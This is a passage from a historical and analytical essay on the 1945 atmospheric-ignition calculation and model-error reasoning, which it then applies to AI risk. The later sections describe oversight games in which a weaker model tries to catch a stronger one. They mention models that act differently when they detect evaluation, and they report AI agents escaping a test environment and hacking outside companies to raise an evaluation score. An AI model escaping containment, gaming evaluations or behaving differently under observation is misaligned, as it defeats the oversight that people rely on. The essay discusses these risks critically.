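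The 1953 paper alone therefore could not settle the question. Wiescher and Langanke, who also draw on a second paper from that year, conclude that the measurements by Zucker and others showed fusion to be less likely than the geometric cross section in LA-602 implied.

Later experiments provided firmer numbers. Switkowski, Stokstad and Wieland (1976), in *Measurement of fusion cross sections for 14N + 14N*, detected gamma rays from the newly formed nuclei and used them to calculate absolute cross sections at collision energies from the Coulomb barrier down to about 4.6 MeV. A simple model of nuclei penetrating a barrier reproduced their results. They found no sign of a resonance, the possibility that had worried Bethe in 1946, though carbon and oxygen do show resonances when they fuse. At the University of Notre Dame, DeYoung later measured the same reaction from 7 to 25 MeV, the range that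 matters most for air at 10 MeV. The fusion cross section levelled off at a lower value than physicists had expected from earlier work.

Measurements still do not reach the lowest relevant energies. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the nuclei that fuse in air heated to a few million degrees have energies of only a few hundred thousand electronvolts, less than a tenth of the lowest energy in the 1976 experiment. Physicists still rely on the theory of tunnelling at these energies, but they now have measurements at slightly higher energies that agree with it.

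Trinity took place more than six years before the Oak Ridge cyclotron was ready, so the 1945 conclusion depended instead on a theoretical upper limit for the cross section and on how little air a bomb could heat. The experiments later confirmed that the limit was safe. If they had found a cross section well above 3.2 barns, it would have meant that only the small size of the bomb had protected the physicists.

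### Larger bombs and the evidence of survival

The bomb tests were the most direct experiment, and their yields grew enormously over time. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the fear of a chain reaction in the atmosphere persisted throughout the testing programme. Underwater explosions raised further questions because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. Scientists also considered whether the oxygen in water might fuse.

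| Test | Year | Approximate yield | Multiple of Trinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 1945 | 20 kilotons | 1 |
| Ivy Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen device | 1952 | 10 megatons | 500 |
| Castle Bravo | 1954 | 15 megatons | 750 |
| Soviet "Tsar Bomba" | 1961 | 50 megatons | 2,500 |

The largest nuclear explosion ever was the Soviet test of 1961 over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. It is good evidence that Trinity could not have ignited the air, since a small explosion is very unlikely to do so if one 2,500 times as powerful did not. However, nobody had this evidence in 1945. Whether the decision to test was a good one depends on how large the risk looked on the information available then, not on how the test turned out.

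The safe outcome of the 1945 test is weak evidence about how high the physicists should have put the risk beforehand. If they should have put the chance of ignition at one in ten, which would have been intolerable, the test would still have had a nine in ten chance of ending safely. One safe test therefore hardly distinguishes a risk of that size from no risk at all.

Repetition normally solves this problem, but it helps less here because the tests were not independent. Countries have conducted more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of disaster, the odds of surviving them all would be about one in 10²³. But whether air ignites at a given temperature depends on the same nuclear physics every time, so a hundred similar bombs provide little more evidence than the first, and only a larger or different bomb tests the air under new conditions.

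A further difficulty is that nobody would have survived to record the ignition of the atmosphere. Anyone who looks back on Trinity will therefore find that the world survived, whether the risk was one in a million or one in two. This problem does not arise with ordinary accidents such as plane crashes, which leave most people alive to count them.

Philosophers disagree about how much this should discount the evidence. Some hold that survivors can learn nothing from their survival, because they could not have observed anything else. Others compare them to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of good marksmen and hears them all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead either, but can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Even on this view, surviving one test is only weak evidence against a risk of one in ten.

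Measurements of bomb tests avoid the problem because people could have made them whatever the result. They are therefore better evidence about the danger than the fact that everyone is still here. If some of the nitrogen around a bomb had burned and the reaction had then died out, many people would have lived to measure the extra energy. Burning one hundred-thousandth of the nitrogen within 300 metres would have released about 15 megatons. Physicists have never needed burning nitrogen to explain the yield of a test, and the fireballs were thousands of times cooler than the air in LA-602's most dangerous case.

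### Castle Bravo

One test released far more energy than its designers expected, though the air played no part in the error. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The Los Alamos physicists had predicted about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that the heavier one, lithium-7, would be practically inert. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced more material for fusion.

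The radioactive fallout spread much farther than the planners had allowed for, because of unfavourable winds as well as the high yield. It fell on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, about 150 kilometres to the east, and people there suffered nausea, skin burns and hair loss. American forces did not evacuate them until about two days after the explosion. Many who were small children at the time later developed thyroid tumours. The islanders returned in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they feared the atoll was still contaminated. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

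The same laboratory underestimated Bravo's yield, and its mistake, like the harmless omission of carbon-14 from LA-602, concerned a reaction between neutrons and a light nucleus. But the Bravo prediction was a best estimate, which could easily turn out too low, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately exaggerated the danger in LA-602.

If LA-602 had underestimated the energy gain by a factor of 2.5, as Bravo's designers underestimated the bomb's yield, the safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen to 0.64, well below the break-even value of 1. Trinity would still have been far too small to ignite the air. Hydrogen bombs had a smaller margin, because the reaction that produces carbon and oxygen required only about 35 megatons. Bravo's designers expected this figure to be almost six times the bomb's yield, but it was only 2.3 times the yield.

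## Ord's criticism and the use of the case in arguments about AI

The philosopher Toby Ord treats Castle Bravo as evidence about Trinity. He accepts that the air could not have ignited, but doubts that the physicists of 1945 could have been sure enough of this to act on it.

### Ord's case against the decision

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's question seriously and assigning some of their best people to it, when other teams might have dismissed it. But wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people who checked it were also building the bomb and thought their country needed it, which gave them a motive to find it safe. Ord also questions whether one nation, let alone a few of its scientists, was entitled to decide for everyone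 else that the checking had been thorough enough.

Ord cites Bravo as evidence that such people make serious mistakes. The Los Alamos physicists had spent much longer on the bomb's yield than on ignition, and by 1954 they knew more about fusion, yet they missed the contribution of lithium-7. Ord thinks we should demand a chance of major error below 1% in a case like this, and he is not convinced that the wartime group met that standard. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he writes that the physicists got one of two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. He concludes that nobody should risk humanity's future on such a record, not that the risk of ignition was 50%.

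Ord suggests two remedies that were compatible with secrecy. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against the test, and a separate group of physicists could have worked through the problem without seeing the first group's answer. The history of the project supports the second idea, because outsiders twice found errors that able groups had missed. He recounts that the Americans went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would work, until British physicists told them. The British had wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for reactors, and learned of their mistake from the Americans.

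Stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, however. Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a German bomb could also have ignited the atmosphere. In 1942 the only complete remedy would have been to warn the enemy. By July 1945 this excuse no longer applied, because Germany had surrendered in May and no other country was close to a test. Delaying a few months for an independent check might have hurt the war effort against Japan, but it would not have allowed another country to test a bomb first.

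### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord had already worked on the general problem with two colleagues. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if its reasoning is sound. The full risk has a second part, which comes from model error, the possibility that the calculation is itself wrong:

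P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the reported chance of some disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the true risk about a thousand times the reported figure. Even if the reported chance is zero, the possibility of a flaw still adds one in a million. The same correction applies to Bethe's statement that ignition was "simply impossible".

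A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the leading ones get. Hospital staff also know that lives depend on their arithmetic, and they get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Physicists may well do better, but probably not by many orders of magnitude.

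Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the background theory, in the model built on it, and in the arithmetic. LA-602 relied on quantum tunnelling theory and the physics of radiation, which were well understood by 1945, and other people could repeat its arithmetic. Its weakest part was the model, meaning the list of reactions and energy losses that the physicists thought worth including. Bravo's error was also in the model.

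One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a risk as raise it. This is true of a risk near 50%, but an estimate already close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. A second objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Neither reply applies to the bomb test, because Teller's worry did have a mechanism and holding off the test could not have ignited the air.

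### What Compton's threshold would have allowed

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all, the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton, equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues use the same arithmetic for particle colliders. They argue that, whatever one's attitude to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the corresponding number of people.

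An expected 7,000 deaths would be outrageous for a scientific experiment, but less obviously so for a weapon in wartime, because the Second World War killed more than 20,000 people on an average day. A general who counted only expected deaths might have readily accepted Compton's limit, though most of the people at risk had no say and many lived in countries that were not at war with Japan.

The expected loss grows if it includes people who were not yet born. About ten billion people have been born since Trinity, which adds 30,000 lives at the same odds, and later generations would add more, with no obvious place to stop. Ord and colleagues think the loss of all future generations may be the largest part of what is at stake. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would keep the figure at 7,000. Physics cannot settle this disagreement, which greatly affects how small a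 risk must be to be acceptable.

Compton's own words suggest a stricter standard. Ord quotes him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, this standard allows no risk at all, and if Ord is right about model error, no calculation could have shown that the risk was zero.

### How good are the replies?

A defender of the physicists can accept the formula and still argue that the second part was tiny. Even with Ord's 1% chance of a major error, the total would have stayed below Compton's threshold if fewer than 3 in 10,000 such errors would have led to ignition. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely ignition was if the calculation was wrong.

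*The Precipice* counts the ignition calculation and the prediction of Castle Bravo's yield as one success and one failure of the same kind, which is misleading. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, whereas Trinity was at least 2,000 times too small to ignite the air, and at least a million times too small to do so through the reaction the physicists feared most. LA-602 also used assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, and the Bravo prediction did not.

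Ord and colleagues answer that pessimistic values are not enough, because they don't protect against something missing from the model. A safety factor of a million is unreliable if it was calculated from the wrong list of reactions. But to overcome both the energy balance and the size argument, a missing process would have had to work in air far cooler than LA-602's dangerous case. The slow burning of stars is evidence against such a process at those temperatures. That evidence doesn't cover reactions caused by a bomb's neutrons, which are scarce in ordinary stars, and a neutron reaction was what went wrong at Bravo. However, physicists had bombarded nitrogen with neutrons in the laboratory, so they had some evidence about those reactions too.

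Ord and colleagues themselves say that several partly independent arguments are much better than one, and by this reasoning the chance that a flaw would have led to ignition was very small. But this defence relies on LA-602 and on Bethe's article about the stars, both of which appeared in 1946, after Trinity. Konopinski and his colleagues may have worked all of this out before the test, but no surviving document shows that they did. Ord's criticism of the procedure therefore stands, even though he probably makes the physicists look less reliable on this question than they were.

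### LA-602 and the collider review

In a June 2008 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on risks from AI, compared LA-602 with the safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people had feared that the collider might create a black hole, or a form of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Yudkowsky thought LA-602, which was written in secret, read like the work of people who wanted to know the answer, while the RHIC review read like public relations. He concluded that scientists could no longer study such risks honestly in public, because just asking the question threatened their funding.

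Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's secret report was more candid than a document written to reassure the press would probably have been. They called one of their own results "disquieting" and ended by asking for more work. But secrecy doesn't guarantee candour, since the Army's internal history, also secret, presented the same results as an assurance from "science and common sense".

Publication also let outsiders find a mistake in the safety case for RHIC. An influential analysis had put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its reasoning, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far larger than the estimated risk. The wider safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence for the same reason that surviving Trinity is. Max Tegmark and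 Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure for accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held even though the original argument for it was inadequate. By contrast, critics could not read LA-602 until the 1970s.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also campaigns on AI safety, later brought Compton into the debate about AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The researchers had language models play games in which a weaker model tries to catch a stronger one, and used the results to estimate how well oversight would work as the capability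 gap widened.

In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark called on companies to calculate the constant before releasing such a system. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. The newspaper also reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

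Engels and colleagues present their games as simplified and say that more realistic tests could provide an estimate of the real risk. Applying the 90% figure to the world requires assuming that a real superintelligence would try to escape and that the games resemble the ways it might do so. Other experts' estimates vary widely. The paper cites Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, for a negligible probability and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for 10 to 20%.

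The name "Compton constant" also fits poorly. In Buck's account, Compton's number was the most risk he would accept, whereas the Compton constant is an estimate of the risk itself. Reports of Compton's number also vary. The Guardian gives it as one in three million, while Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as 3 in 100,000, which is 90 times higher. The two versions were published within weeks of each other. For the world population of 1945, they would mean about 770 and 69,000 expected deaths respectively.

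Engels and colleagues add that if control of AI is at risk repeatedly, for instance with each new generation, the chance of keeping it shrinks each time. With an independent risk of 10% per generation, it would fall below half after seven. The Trinity case differs because risk did not accumulate in this way over successive tests of similar bombs.

### Two uses of the story in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures. One signer, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, feared an arms race with China and cited the Trinity test. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and tested the bomb anyway, according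 to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatures and comments.

The worry concerned nitrogen, not oxygen, but that is a minor error. The larger problem is the suggestion that the physicists went ahead while they still believed the air might ignite. An online reply to Zhao objected that the physicists had investigated the idea before the test and satisfied themselves that the probability was zero. This is closer to the truth but overstates their certainty, since Teller's letter to Fermi and the caveats in LA-602 both suggest that some doubt remained.

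Zhao's main point, that rivalry makes governments accept risks they would otherwise refuse, doesn't depend on the detail. Trinity is only a moderate example. Oppenheimer raised the alarm and Bethe and Konopinski checked it despite the race with Germany, but the race helped to keep the check inside the project. When Ord drew lessons from the bomb for new technologies in 2022, he hoped these technologies would escape a similar arms race because the world was not on the brink of total war. The petition suggests that many people inside the AI companies no longer share that hope.

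In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training, pairs the nitrogen calculation with the Bravo test and is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium and not nitrogen. He is less interested in whether they were reckless than in dangers that nature may contain and no one yet knows about, since lithium-7 behaved as it did regardless of what the designers believed. He argues that a superintelligence might speed up discovery tenfold or a hundredfold and turn up many such dangers, while defences often depend on institutions, which change slowly.

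This use of the case is easier to defend than Zhao's because it does not depend on what anyone believed in July 1945. But it makes the outcome sound more like luck than it was, given the safety margins calculated in LA-602.

### No LA-602 for AI

The physicists could write LA-602 because they already had most of the theory they needed to put an upper limit on the energy gain and compare it with the loss. To do the same for AI, someone would have to identify a quantity that must pass a known value before humans lose control, and then show that a given system cannot reach that value. Nobody has a theory that would let them do this. Scores from games measure how existing models performed, and extrapolating from them to much stronger systems is more like the reasoning Teller complained about than like the bound in LA-602.

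Unlike nitrogen nuclei, AI systems may also respond to being tested. Cross sections measured at Oak Ridge still apply inside a fireball, but a model that behaves well in an evaluation may behave differently elsewhere, particularly if it can tell when it is being evaluated.

Sceptics can also use the lack of theory against the warnings about AI. Teller's colleagues could refute him because he named a specific reaction. Warnings about superintelligence are vaguer, and it is hard to bound a process that nobody has described in detail. This objection has weakened since AI systems began to fail in relevant ways. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Such incidents are far from a loss of control over the world, but people can count and study them. Ord and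 colleagues recommend checking estimates of rare disasters against smaller and more common ones, which the physicists of 1945 could not do because they had no small atmospheric fires to study.

### Numbers or words

People who work at AI companies often describe these risks in words rather than numbers. In comments that akrolsmir copied from "Pacing the Frontier", Nate Kratzer of Meta wrote that the risk of catastrophic outcomes is "high enough to be worth taking seriously", and Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that most industry leaders see an "uncomfortably high probability" that things could go terribly wrong.

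The best reason for companies to refuse Tegmark's request is that a number with no theory behind it is only an opinion but can look like a measurement. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be dozens of orders of magnitude greater, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the actual risk. A company under commercial pressure could produce a similarly comforting number, and readers might trust it more than a vague phrase.

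Tegmark answers, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". The philosopher Huw Price supports him on the general point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself a choice, and that the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss a risk to everyone. As a very crude upper limit for AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, which is 30 times stricter than Compton's threshold. A phrase like "worth taking seriously" is too vague to show whether a risk meets such a standard.

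Even a wrong number can also be useful, because it shows how far people disagree. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Neither group had data from a large statistical trial. But if both had called the risk low, nobody would have noticed that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.
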